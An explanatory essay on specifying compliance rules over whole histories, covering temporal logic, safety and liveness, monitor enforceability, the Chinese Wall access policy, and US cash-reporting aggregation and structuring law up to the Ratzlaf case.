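# Compliance rules over whole interaction histories, and why they are hard to specify

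## What a rule over a history is

A compliance predicate tests whether recorded conduct obeys a rule. Some rules can be checked against a single event, such as one car passing a speed camera. Other rules apply to a whole sequence, such as a customer's cash deposits over a month, a user's posts, a conversation with a chatbot, or the commands an AI agent issues to other software. Banks, website operators and security engineers write rules over sequences because events that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together.

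In computer security, for example, a machine's owner may let an outside program read files and send messages over the network, but forbid it to send messages once it has read a file, since they could carry the file's contents away. Schneider (2000) works through this rule, called "no Send after FileRead", in *Enforceable Security Policies*.

No test applied to single events can express it. The proof takes three lines:

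1. Suppose a test passes or fails each event by that event alone, and a sequence complies exactly when all its events pass.
2. A lone read complies, so "read" passes; a lone send complies, so "send" passes.
3. Then every sequence of reads and sends passes, including a read followed by a send, which the rule forbids.

A stricter event test that fails every send would stop the leak, but it would also stop a program that sends without ever having opened a file. Schneider makes the general point that enforcing a stronger policy also enforces the weaker one, but can block behavior that the weaker one allows. In the extreme case, the stronger policy permits nothing.

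So the rule has to be a function of the whole sequence. The ordered sequence of events so far is the *history* (formal papers call it a trace), and a *history predicate* is a rule that takes a history and returns a verdict. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define one for AI systems that outsiders can observe only through what goes in and what comes out. An event in their definition is a pair, one input and the output that followed it, and the predicate is a function

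f : (I × O)⁺ → V

where I is the set of possible inputs, O the set of possible outputs, V the set of verdicts, and the plus sign means "any finite sequence of one or more". A program that computes f as events arrive is a *monitor*. The same program can audit an old log: run it on the first event, then on the first two, and so on to the end.

### Why two verdicts are too few

V needs more than "complies" and "violates" because a monitor sees an unfinished history. One of the customer-service rules in Alamdari and colleagues is "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." For a single order, if the shop ships before payment is confirmed, it breaks the rule, whatever happens next. If payment is confirmed first, the rule is met for good, because any later shipment comes after payment. If the customer has only asked about sizes so far, either outcome is still possible.

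A history therefore gets one of three verdicts. It is *satisfied* if every possible continuation complies, *violated* if no continuation complies, and *undecided* otherwise. The scheme comes from work by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart on runtime verification, which checks programs while they run. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, defend it against the alternative of treating the events seen so far as a complete history. They point out that the system carries on after the monitor's last reading, and only the observation is finite. They also prefer to treat "undecided" as a verdict not yet reached rather than as a third truth value.

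For many everyday rules, the verdict is never "satisfied". Under the rule "no Send after FileRead", a program that has read a file and sent nothing may still send something later, so the verdict stays undecided as long as the program doesn't break the rule. In practice, people read "undecided" as "compliant so far", which is harmless for a rule that can be broken but never conclusively satisfied.

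A monitor that stores only the verdicts on the parts of a compound rule can get the verdict on the whole wrong, because two undecided parts can form either a satisfied rule or an undecided one. Amjad and colleagues give the formula "eventually a, or eventually not a". Before anything has happened, each half is undecided, but the whole is already satisfied because the next event must make one half true. In "eventually b, or eventually not c", both halves also start undecided, but the whole is undecided too.

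### Operators for order in time

*Temporal logic* is a family of formal languages for writing such rules. It combines yes-or-no facts about each step, such as "ship" or "paid", with operators that relate one step to others. A labelling function has to extract the facts from the raw text or data. Linear Temporal Logic, the best known of these languages, has the operators "always" and "eventually" for the future, and some versions add "once" and "since" for the past.

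| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds now and at every later step | always (red light → stop) |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later step | always (invoice received → eventually invoice paid) |
| once p | p holds now or held at some earlier step | always (ship → once payment confirmed) |
| p since q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step after that | always (transfer → (no logout since login)) |

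The arrow means that if the left side holds at a step, the right side must hold at that step too. The file-reading rule becomes `always (send → not once read)`.

Past operators suit compliance work because many rules have the form "when you do this, that must already have happened". At every step, the history so far determines whether the past part of such a formula is true, and only the "always" applied to it depends on the future.

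Linear Temporal Logic has another future operator, "until". The standard version is strong, meaning that "p until q" requires q to happen at some point, as Amjad and colleagues note of their own definition. A rule writer will naturally use "until" to translate "do not ship until payment is confirmed", but the resulting rule also requires that payment is eventually confirmed. A visitor who browses, buys nothing and receives nothing would break it. The version with "once" in the table does not require a payment.

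### Safety, liveness and deadlines

The two halves of that strong "until" are of different kinds, and the difference decides what a monitor can report. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that the field still uses. They treat a property P as the set of infinite histories that comply. P is a *safety property* if every history σ outside P has some point i after which no rescue is possible:

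σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ[..i]β ∉ P

Here σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ. Informally, something bad happens at an identifiable moment and is, in their word, "irremediable". "Do not ship before payment" is a safety property because the violation happens when the parcel leaves unpaid, and a later payment does not undo it. First come, first served is also a safety property. It is violated as soon as a later request is served while an earlier one is still waiting.

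P is a *liveness property* if no finite history is ever beyond rescue:

for every finite α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

"Every invoice is eventually paid" is a liveness property, because a company could still pay all its outstanding invoices tomorrow, no matter how many there are or how long they have gone unpaid.

This makes monitoring difficult. Amjad and colleagues take the same pattern in the form "every request is eventually acknowledged" and show that no finite history settles whether the rule is met. Any finite history will break the rule if it is followed by endless requests and no acknowledgement, but will meet it if followed by endless acknowledgements. So the monitor returns "undecided" forever. One proposed solution is a provisional verdict, which judges the history as if it ended at the moment of checking. In an example from the same paper, a light flashes on and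 off without end, and the rule is that it must be on infinitely often. The light obeys the rule, but the provisional verdict flips with every flash because it depends only on the last reading. A company that pays every bill but always has at least one open would be judged noncompliant at every inspection.

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Every invoice is paid within 30 days" is a safety property because it is violated at an identifiable moment, when the thirtieth day ends with the bill unpaid. Schneider gives a similar example for shared computers, where the rule that nobody is denied a resource forever becomes a safety property if it sets a fixed maximum waiting time. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes this change to the fact that time keeps advancing. A promise of a response "soon, within a certain amount of time" has many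 of the characteristics of safety, while a promise of an eventual response is classic liveness.

A deadline is violated when something doesn't happen, and a payment that never arrives leaves no record. The history must therefore include events that mark the passing of time, such as a tick at midnight, or the monitor will have no event to react to.

Few real rules are purely safety or purely liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. Their example is the strong "until", which splits into "nothing out of order happens before q" and "q eventually happens". Someone drafting a rule can use the theorem to separate what the rule forbids, which a monitor can judge as events arrive, from what it requires to happen eventually, and then ask whether that requirement should have a deadline. A monitor can prevent violations, as well as detect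 them, only if the rule is a safety property, and even then not always.

### Summary state

The three-line proof showed that an event test fails when its only input is the event. It succeeds if it also gets one bit recording whether a file has been read, so it doesn't need the entire history. In Schneider's treatment of the file-reading rule, the monitor is an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, and a read moves it to the second, which has no permitted move for a send.

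That bit is an instance of *summary state*, which is what a monitor must store about the past to evaluate the next event correctly. Any history predicate can become a test on the pair (state, next event) if the monitor carries the right state forward. This is trivially true because the state could be a full copy of the history, so what matters is how much smaller the state can be.

How much of a history a monitor must remember follows from an idea that John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed in the late 1950s. Two histories are interchangeable if they lead to the same verdicts whatever happens next. A monitor can ignore differences between interchangeable histories, but it must tell all others apart, because otherwise some continuation would lead it to a wrong verdict. The smallest state it can keep therefore records only which class of interchangeable histories the current one belongs to,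 and a finite-state machine can monitor the rule exactly when the number of classes is finite.

Counting the classes of equivalent histories shows how much memory a rule needs before anyone writes code. For example, if an account's withdrawals are capped at $10,000 a day, two histories with $4,000 withdrawn so far today are equivalent, even if the individual withdrawals differ. The state is therefore one number, today's total. In whole cents, there are 1,000,001 possible totals within the cap, which fit into 20 bits.

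"Never pay the same payee twice" requires far more memory. If two histories have different sets of past payees, someone has been paid in one and not in the other. A payment to that person would break the rule only in the history where they were already paid, so the two histories need different labels. With a million possible payees, a label needs a million bits in the worst case, and if new payees can always appear, there is no upper bound.

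Other rules concern meaning, such as "never contradict what you told this customer earlier". A future reply could contradict any earlier assertion, so two conversations that differ in a single assertion are not interchangeable. Nobody can say in advance which sentences are safe to discard, so the state may have to be the whole text. A short formula can hide how much text must be kept. In the framework of Alamdari and colleagues, the labelling function may take the entire sequence of inputs and outputs as its argument, because one output often shows only some of the relevant facts. The formula's own state can then be a bit or two, while the labelling function rereads the conversation every time.

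Temporal formulas have standard methods for computing the state. Each past operator requires remembering one bit. "Once p" is true now if p is true now or "once p" was true a step ago; "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true a step ago. For the future operators, Alamdari and colleagues use a rewriting technique called progression, in which the state is itself a formula that describes what must hold over the rest of the history. For example, suppose the formula is "always (invoice received → eventually invoice paid)". After an invoice arrives, it becomes "eventually invoice paid, and always (invoice received → eventually invoice paid)". A payment removes the first clause. They chose progression over a compiled automaton partly because people can read the remaining formula, and partly because they can add a new rule without a rebuild.

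That example fails with two invoices, though. Both arrivals add the same clause, "eventually invoice paid", and one payment deletes it, so the second supplier can wait forever without a breach. The formula's facts record that an invoice arrived or a payment was made, but not which invoice was involved. Although this isn't apparent from the English sentence, a correct version needs a separate fact for each invoice, and its state is then the set of unpaid invoices, which grows and shrinks as invoices arrive and are paid.

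Cryptographers use "compliance predicate" in a narrower sense. In *Proof-carrying data* (2012), by Chiesa and Tromer, it is a check that every step of a computation spread over many machines must satisfy. Each message carries a short proof that the steps leading to it passed the check. The check is local, meaning that it covers only a machine's own input, incoming data and outgoing data (*Breaking the O(√n)-Bit Barrier*, 2020). A rule about the computation's past therefore also has to rely on state carried forward, in this case inside the messages.

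### Rules that no single history can settle

Some rules cannot be checked by remembering more of a single history. Suppose a lender must give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in their sex. Each applicant's history may look unremarkable. Whether refusing one applicant broke the rule depends on what the lender told the other, or would have told the other if that person had applied.

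*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave rules of this sort their name. A history predicate sorts single histories into good and bad, while a *hyperproperty* sorts whole systems, where a system is the set of all the histories it could produce. The paper's leading example is noninterference, a secrecy rule under which the commands of users with high clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance see. Judging one history under this rule requires a second history in which the secret commands never occurred. A rule about an average can be of either kind. "The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a rule about single histories, while "the mean over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is tolerable if enough other runs are fast.

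The paper also gives an example that suggests a good test for telling the two apart. A system may output 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. Now restrict the system so that it always outputs the secret bit. Every remaining history was possible before, but the system now breaks the rule. This cannot happen with a history predicate, because removing histories from a compliant system leaves only compliant ones. So if restricting a compliant system can make it break a rule, the rule is a hyperproperty.

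A monitor can check part of such a rule by merging logs. If one history covers all of the lender's applicants, a predicate can compare two who closely resemble each other, but it can't make the comparison if no similar person applied.

### The choices behind a one-line rule

Merging logs changes whose history the rule applies to. A rule writer has to specify whose history that is, which events count, how far back the rule reaches, what it computes over that period, where the threshold lies, what verdicts are possible, and what response follows. Rules written in ordinary sentences leave most of this open, even when they sound complete. One example from Alamdari and colleagues is "Do not process transactions that exceed an account's daily limit".

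The rule presumably covers withdrawals, but it is unclear whether it also covers transfers, card payments or the bank's own fees. A rule's *subject* is the person, account or system to whom it attributes a history. Here the subject is the account, so a customer with three accounts has three limits. Making the customer the subject would leave one limit, but someone would then have to work out that the three accounts belong to the same person.

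"Daily" implies a *window* but doesn't define it. If it means the calendar day, someone can withdraw the full limit at 23:59 and again at 00:01. If it means the last 24 hours, they can't, but the summary state is no longer one number, because the monitor must keep the time and amount of each recent withdrawal to remove it from the total when it expires. The *aggregate*, the quantity computed over the window, is probably a sum, although the sentence could also mean a cap on each transaction. A sum of withdrawals within one calendar day can only rise, so a breach is final and the rule is a safety property. If deposits are subtracted from withdrawals, the total can fall back below the limit by evening, so the rule has to specify whether it applies at every moment or only at the close of the day.

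The threshold needs a number and a decision about the boundary; "exceed" lets a customer take exactly $10,000. Anyone who knows the number can stop just short of it. The verdict can be one of the three values, but the definition of f also allows a numerical score, which suits a bank that wants to rank accounts for review. The response could be to refuse the transaction, to hold it until a person approves it, or to let it through and report it the next day. If the bank refuses a withdrawal, the rule must also specify whether the attempt counts toward the day's total. If it does, a customer who mistakenly types an extra zero has no access to the account until midnight.

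## The Chinese Wall rule, and which rules a monitor can enforce

Access control, the part of computer security that decides who may open which file, has a well-known history rule that comes from finance. A consultant who advises a bank learns its confidential plans, so the consulting firm has to keep that consultant away from the files of competing banks. This barrier is called a Chinese Wall. Brewer and Nash (1989) formalized the practice in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. At the time, the UK Stock Exchange's requirements for such walls had the authority of law, and in some countries a firm had a defence against charges of insider dealing if it could show it had enforced the policy.

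In their model each file concerns one company, and companies that compete with each other form a *conflict class*. A consultant may open a file if either

- it belongs to a company whose files the consultant has already opened, or
- it belongs to a conflict class in which the consultant has opened nothing.

Suppose the system holds files on Bank A, Bank B and one oil company. The banks form one conflict class and the oil company is alone in another. A new consultant makes four requests:

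| Request | Decision | Companies still available afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Oil company file | Granted: the consultant has opened nothing yet | Oil company, Bank A, Bank B |
| Bank A file | Granted: the consultant has opened no bank's files | Oil company, Bank A |
| Bank B file | Refused: Bank B competes with Bank A | Oil company, Bank A |
| Another Bank A file | Granted: same company as before | Oil company, Bank A |

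Before the second request, the consultant could have chosen either bank, but not both. After choosing Bank A, the consultant could no longer read Bank B's file. Nothing about that file changed, and a colleague who has opened no bank's files can still read it.

A fixed list of permissions can't enforce the Chinese Wall rule, because it doesn't record which files a consultant has already opened. The firm could assign each consultant one bank in advance, but Brewer and Nash point out that management may want to move someone from Bank A to Bank B when a colleague falls ill. That move is acceptable only if the person has not yet opened a Bank A file.

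The free choice can leave the firm unable to cover every company. It needs at least as many consultants as there are companies in its largest conflict class, and even that may not be enough. In an example from the same paper, five analysts cover five car makers, one each, but all five have also chosen the same oil company. Nobody may now open the files of the oil company's competitor, although every analyst has followed the rule.

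Brewer and Nash record every access in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. The rule on reading can be enforced with less information. Since nobody can have opened the files of two companies in one class, the summary state for each consultant needs only one entry per class, which is either the company chosen or "none yet". The example needs no entry for the oil company, because it has no competitor in the system, so each consultant has three possible states: no bank, Bank A or Bank B.

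### The rule as a formula

Bauer, Goré and Tiu (2009), in *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring*, wrote the rule in a temporal logic that has only past operators. Each event is an access with four parts: the user s, the file o, the company d and the conflict class c. The formula, with line breaks added between its clauses, is

```
∀(s, o, d, c) : access.
     ¬X⁻¹⊤
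  ∨  X⁻¹F⁻¹ ∃(s′, o′, d′, c′) : access. s = s′ ∧ d = d′
  ∨  X⁻¹G⁻¹ ∀(s′, o′, d′, c′) : access. s = s′ → ¬(c = c′)
```

X⁻¹ means "at the previous step", F⁻¹ is the operator "once" (now or at some earlier step), G⁻¹ means "now and at every earlier step", and ⊤ is a statement that is always true. The top line makes the formula apply to whatever access is happening now, and at least one of the three clauses below it must hold:

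- `¬X⁻¹⊤`: there is no previous step, so this is the first event in the log.
- `X⁻¹F⁻¹ ∃…`: at some earlier step the same user opened a file of the same company.
- `X⁻¹G⁻¹ ∀…`: at every earlier step, any file that this user opened was in a different conflict class.

The clause about the empty past matters only for the first event. A consultant who joins later has no earlier accesses to compare, so the last clause holds automatically. The other two clauses need the X⁻¹ in front of them. Without it, "some earlier step" would include the present one, and every access would be allowed because it is to the same company as itself.

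That detail also makes the rule depend on what the log records. Suppose the system refuses a request for Bank B but logs it as an access event anyway. When the consultant asks again, the log contains an earlier "access" to Bank B by the same user, so the middle clause holds and the formula permits the read. To prevent users from defeating the rule by asking twice, the history must contain only granted accesses or mark refusals as a different kind of event.

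The formula also differs from Brewer and Nash's own axiom, which requires *every* earlier access by the user to have been either to the same company or in a different class. The two agree as long as the user has complied. But if someone overrides the system in an emergency and a Bank A consultant reads a Bank B file, the formula then permits access to both banks' files, because the consultant has opened files from each before, while the axiom refuses access to both, because each bank conflicts with the other. Both are faithful translations of the same English sentence, which did not cover this case.

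### The rule on writing

Restricting which files consultants can read is not enough if they can also write. Suppose John may read files on Bank A and the oil company, and Jane may read files on Bank B and the oil company. If a program running for John copies Bank A's plans into an oil company file, Jane can read them there and so have information on both banks, although neither has opened a forbidden file.

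Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule on writing. A user may write to a file only if the rule on reading allows access to it and the user can read no confidential file of any other company. (Data disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from doesn't count as confidential.)

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that this makes the system nearly useless for work. A consultant who has read the files of one company can write only to that company's files. After reading a second company's files, the consultant can't write anything. In the example above, opening the oil company's file didn't restrict what else the consultant could read, but once the consultant has also read Bank A's files, they can't write to any file.

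Sandhu traced the problem to the word "subject", which Brewer and Nash used for both a person and the programs running on that person's behalf. The rule on writing is aimed at Trojan horses, programs that secretly copy data while doing something useful. It can't stop a dishonest consultant, who can pass on secrets by telephone. So Sandhu applied the rule only to programs. Each person has a label listing the company they have chosen in each conflict class, and the label grows as they read. At login, the person picks a session label that their own label covers, and every program in the session keeps that label.

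If Jane has read files on Bank B and the oil company, she can log in for Bank B and edit its files, then log in again for the oil company and edit its files. No program in either session can access both sets of files. If she needs to compare the two companies, she can log in under a label that names both, but her programs can then write only to files that carry both names, and John, who has read Bank A's files, can't open them. This scheme lets people work while keeping the protection against Trojan horses. Sandhu's label for a person is also the summary state for the rule on reading.

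The original rule on writing is also ambiguous. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) asked whether writing to a file counts as accessing it. If so, a consultant who writes a report into Bank A's files is committed to Bank A. Otherwise, a consultant who has read nothing can write into every company's files, but loses that freedom at the first read. They found support for both interpretations in the literature, disagreed among themselves, and formalized both. They also stress that reading a file in one place ends the right to write in another without any explicit step. The system must therefore recheck the rule at every write, and they suggest that this burden may be one reason a Unix version of the Chinese Wall left the rule out.

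### What a monitor that only halts can enforce

The Chinese Wall rule on reading is easy to enforce because the system can refuse a forbidden read before it happens. Schneider asked which rules have this advantage in general. He considered a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program when its next step would break the rule, and showed that it can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. The argument is as follows:

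1. The monitor watches a single run and has no access to the other runs that the program could have produced. The rule must therefore be a predicate p on single histories.
2. The monitor has no access to the future. Suppose a history breaks the rule now, but a later event would repair it. The program might stop before that event, so the monitor has to halt it immediately. If p rejects a history, it must therefore reject every continuation too: ¬p(τ) ⇒ ¬p(τσ) for every σ.
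3. The monitor must act after finitely many steps. If p rejects a history, even an endless one, it must already reject some finite beginning of it: ¬p(σ) ⇒ there is an i such that ¬p(σ[..i]).

Together, the last two conditions mean that every violation has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant, which is the definition of a safety property.

Schneider calls the corresponding machine a *security automaton*. The two-state machine for the file-reading rule is an example. In the banking example, the automaton for one consultant has three states, "no bank", "Bank A" and "Bank B", and has no move for a Bank B read from the state "Bank A". A real file system would refuse the read and let the consultant continue, but Schneider notes that adding this milder response doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

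Halting can't enforce every rule. In commerce, for example, a security automaton can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can simply stop.

### Monitors that hold back or add events

A monitor that can do more than halt the program can enforce more rules. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress an event while the program continues, and insert events that the program never issued. They required enforcement to be *sound*, meaning that the resulting events always obey the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

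One example is a market in which anyone who takes n apples must pay for n apples, in either order. This rule is not a safety property, because taking apples before paying breaks it but a later payment repairs the violation. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot reliably enforce the rule when a customer takes apples first. If it lets the event through, the customer may never pay, and if it halts the program, it may stop an honest purchase. An edit automaton can hold the event back until it sees the next one. If that is the payment, the automaton releases both events together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and aborts the purchase.

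The same method works for any rule on single histories that a computer can check, provided every run eventually ends. The monitor holds back all events until the sequence so far obeys the rule, releases them, and starts holding back again. It leaves a compliant run unchanged and cuts a noncompliant run to its longest compliant beginning.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), a later paper by the same three researchers, extends the theory to runs that never end. For these runs, the method works if compliant runs keep returning to a point where the rule is satisfied and noncompliant runs eventually stop doing so. These rules, which the researchers call infinite renewal properties, include every safety property, some liveness properties, and some rules that are neither.

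These results assume that a delay does no harm. If transparency also requires the monitor to pass on each event of a compliant run before it considers the next one, and the program could produce any sequence of events, edit automata enforce exactly the safety properties, just as halting monitors do. Ligatti and colleagues say that this stricter standard is usually the right one for interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue. For example, a monitor can't postpone a file read until later events show that it was acceptable, because the consultant needs the contents to continue.

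Inserting events has limits too. The monitor can't insert an event that requires a password or a secret key it doesn't have.

### Events that a monitor cannot block

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. For example, it can't enforce Schneider's limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. It can enforce a limit measured in the program's own steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

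Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built a theory on this difference. They divide events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that are *only observable*, such as a clock tick. They then compare two rules with the same time limit:

- After a failed action, nobody may log in for 3 time units.
- The system must deliver on every request within 3 time units.

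Both are safety properties. To enforce the rule on logins, the monitor records the failure, counts the ticks, and blocks logins until enough time has passed. It can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can still enforce the rule because only a login would break it.

By contrast, a monitor can report a violation of the delivery rule but can't prevent it. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the history still complies. If the next event is a fourth tick, the deadline has passed, and the monitor has no way to block a tick.

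Basin and colleagues turned the comparison into an exact test. A halting monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets three conditions. First, every violation must become irreparable at an event that the monitor could have blocked. Second, a program must be able to decide whether any given finite history can still be part of a compliant one. Third, the empty history must comply. Schneider's result could only show that a rule is unenforceable, but this test also guarantees that a monitor exists for every rule that passes. If a finite-state machine describes the rule, an algorithm can decide whether it is enforceable. No algorithm can do this for every rule that needs an unbounded stack, such as a rule that a system must undo its actions in reverse order after a failure.

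A monitor with the power to act can meet some deadlines itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on enforcing the European Union's data protection law, marks each kind of event as observable, suppressable or causable, depending on what the system lets the monitor do. If "deliver" is causable, the monitor can enforce the delivery rule by making the delivery just before the deadline. This is realistic when the required action is deleting a database record, but not when it is delivering a parcel.

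*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFENCE, a system that enforces history predicates inside the Linux kernel. One of its rules targets an intruder who reads a private login key, connects to another machine on the port used for remote logins, and then starts a new program. Each step is common in legitimate software, so the monitor allows the first two, records them, and kills the process when it attempts the third. It can do this because the kernel has a hook that runs before a program starts. Some events have only hooks that run afterward, and BPFENCE's compiler rejects any rule meant to block one of those events. Without this check, an operator could install a rule without realizing that it can't block the event.

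### What makes the Chinese Wall case easy

The Chinese Wall rule on reading is an easy case because the system can always block the event that would break the rule, and the summary state is small. The firm has also settled several questions before the monitor starts.

Every file carries the name of its company and conflict class, so the labelling function can look them up without interpreting the file's contents. The exception is the disguised data that everyone may read. Brewer and Nash assume that disguising works and set aside the problem of inference, though they note that disguising requires enough data to hide the source. If a class has only two banks, a Bank A consultant who sees their combined total can subtract Bank A's figures to get Bank B's.

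The classes are fixed, and each company belongs to exactly one, but real conflicts don't always fit this scheme. Capozucca and colleagues cite T. Y. Lin's argument from 1989, the year the model appeared, that two reviewers can each have a conflict with the same author but none with each other. The Unix version therefore uses a table of conflicting pairs instead of classes. Conflicts can also change. If the oil company buys Bank B, a consultant who has read files on Bank A and the oil company now holds the secrets of two competitors. The monitor can at best observe the merger that caused this conflict.

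The system also knows which person is behind each request. Brewer and Nash warn against keeping a separate history for each combination of user and program, since anyone could then read both banks' files by opening them in different programs. Sandhu's version requires each person to have exactly one identity in the system, and leaves administrators to ensure this. BPFENCE has a similar weakness when it keeps a separate history for each process, as in the rule about login keys. Galletta's guarantees assume that attackers don't deliberately divide the steps among several processes.

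Finally, the log must be complete. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, including obscure ones, and that a rule about sending covers only the ones its author has identified. A consulting firm can route every file request through one system, but its consultants also know things they learned elsewhere. Sandhu recommends that a consultant who has already seen a company's secrets elsewhere start with a label that includes that company. The firm has to ask new consultants what they have seen, because its own log for them is empty.

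## US cash reports and the crime of structuring

A Chinese Wall monitor works without information about why a consultant wants a file. US law on cash began with a similarly mechanical rule, based on each person's daily total, and some customers learned to keep their totals below the limit. Congress then made it a crime to do that on purpose, but a list of deposits doesn't show a customer's purpose.

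The daily total comes from rules under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks and other financial businesses must file a *currency transaction report* when someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash. The report identifies the person who carried out the transaction and anyone they were acting for. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Police and tax investigators can search FinCEN's database. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted roughly 167 million of these reports over ten years.

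If the rule covered only single transactions, a customer with $11,000 could avoid a report by going to the counter twice. In 1987 the Treasury therefore began to require banks to add related transactions together. The current version is *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It settles most of the choices that a rule over histories involves:

| Choice | Aggregation rule for banks |
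|---|---|
| Events | Cash transactions at any of the bank's US branches |
| Subject | Any person who, to the bank's knowledge, made the transactions or had others make them on their behalf |
| Window | One business day; deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day |
| Aggregate | Total cash in and, separately, total cash out |
| Threshold | More than $10,000 |

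A total above $10,000 breaks no rule. It only obliges the bank to file a report. For a person P and a business day D, the condition is

In(P, D) > $10,000 or Out(P, D) > $10,000

where In(P, D) is the sum of the cash deposits on day D that the bank knows to be by or for P, and Out(P, D) is the same sum for withdrawals. The summary state is two running totals per person, which go back to zero for each new business day.

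Suppose a customer deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 at another branch in the afternoon. The total is $11,000, so the bank must file a report. It must also file if the customer makes the first deposit on Saturday and the second on Monday, because both count as Monday deposits. But if the second transaction is a withdrawal, the totals are $6,000 in and $5,000 out, and the bank doesn't have to file.

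Suppose the customer deposits $9,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The bank has taken in $27,000 but does not have to file a cash report, because no day's total exceeds $10,000. Adding up deposits over a week would catch this customer, but it would also catch any shop that deposits $2,000 a day, six days a week. The customer could still avoid a report by spreading the money over more weeks, or over more banks, since each bank adds up only its own transactions.

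### Who counts as one person

One deposit can count toward two people's totals. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 into his own account and, later that day, $6,000 into his employer's. The employer's total is $6,000, but the man's is $11,000 because he made both deposits. If the bank knows this, it must file a report.

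Whether the bank knows that one person made both deposits depends on what its tellers write down. Among the banks that GAO interviewed, some recorded who made every cash transaction and some started at a low amount such as $500. Three large banks recorded no names for transactions below $10,000. Those three could take both of the man's deposits without learning that one person made them. A teller who accepts the first $5,000 can't tell whether the man will come back with $6,000, so to match the two deposits, the bank has to take his name when it has no other use for it, and do the same for everyone else who brings in a small amount. The bank that started at $500 told GAO that much of what it collected never led to a report.

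Banks must also decide when to add together the withdrawals of businesses with a common owner. In a 2001 ruling, *Currency Transaction Reporting*, FinCEN considered a Mr. Smith, who held a majority stake in each of three companies that sold and serviced cash machines. Each company had its own tax number and its own account, and each sent an employee to withdraw cash during the day. When one account ran short, the money came from the others, regardless of which company would receive it. The companies also paid all their staff from a single account. FinCEN concluded that they were not operating separately and that the bank should add their withdrawals together, but stressed that Smith's ownership alone would not have been enough.

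The 2012 guidance turned this reasoning into a presumption. Banks should treat separately incorporated businesses as separate persons unless the facts show otherwise. For example, the businesses might share staff and an address, or one company's account might repeatedly pay another's bills or the owner's personal expenses. If Company A deposits $6,000 and Company B deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank files no report if the companies are independent. If they have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds, the bank files one report for $11,000.

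So the bank must first look at how money has moved between the accounts over months to decide whether A and B are one subject. If they are, it applies the one-day total to them jointly from then on. FinCEN doesn't specify how many shared bills make two companies one, and writes that "there are no universal rules applicable to any situation."

Combining too many transactions in one report can also cause problems. Investigators said that it can mix unrelated transactions and make a money trail harder to follow. One large bank told GAO that some of its reports would cover more than 750 parties, so it splits them by region. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements. FinCEN agreed and was still working on its review in June 2025, according to GAO.

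### A second rule, about purpose

Because the reporting threshold is fixed and public, customers know exactly how to avoid a report. In the 1980s, drug traffickers did so by dividing their cash into amounts below $10,000. Several federal appeals courts held that this was not a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's manual entry *2033. Structuring*. Congress responded in 1986 with section 5324 of Title 31, which took effect the following January. Section 5324, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements.

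This offense is called *structuring*. Its definition in FinCEN's regulations drops nearly every parameter of the aggregation rule, and the only fixed element is the purpose of avoiding a currency transaction report. The transactions can be of any amount, on one or more days, and at one or more institutions. The person can act alone or with others, and a single transaction or a failed attempt is enough.

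Under this definition, the three deposits of $9,000 are structuring if the customer had $27,000 and divided it to avoid a report, but not if a shop took in $9,000 each day and deposited it each evening. Someone with $12,000 who deposits $9,500 and keeps the rest at home to avoid a report has committed the offense with one deposit.

The sentencing rules do include a time window and an amount. FindLaw's text of *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives a maximum prison term of five years, which rises to ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

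### Ratzlaf v. United States

Congress had settled that the customer's purpose mattered, but had left open whether the customer also had to know that structuring was a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994).

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. A casino official told him that a cashier's check, which a bank issues against its own funds, would not need to be reported. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks. Banks also have to report large cash payments, so Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks and used eight of them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. No bank received more than $10,000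 from him, so the aggregation rule required no report.

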